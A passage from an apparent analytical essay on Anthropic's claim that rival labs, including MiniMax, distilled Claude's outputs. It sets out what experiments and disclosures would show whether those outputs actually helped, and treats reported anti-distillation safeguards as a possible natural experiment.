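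The laboratory would have to disclose how many of the frontier model's outputs it kept after filtering, at which stage it used them, and what the other copies were trained on instead. It should also publish the pretrained model's score and results from several training runs. It would need to disclose whether the pretraining data already contained a lot of Claude's writing, because then even the copy trained on human-written answers would have learned from Claude. To test Anthropic's claim about time, the laboratory would also have to report how much longer the other copies need to reach the same score.

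The accused laboratories have little reason to publish any of this. Anthropic could run a smaller experiment, since it presumably has records of the prompts and Claude's answers. It could train one copy of an open model on those answers and another on an open teacher model's answers to the same prompts, then publish only the scores. The result might not carry over to MiniMax's model or training recipe, but it would be better evidence of the value of Claude's answers than another count of exchanges.

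A natural experiment may also be under way. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's new safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%, according to the company's early results from October. If the accused laboratories' models now improve more slowly, that would be evidence that Claude's outputs had mattered, but only weak evidence, because the laboratories still have the data they collected earlier and can switch to open models as teachers.
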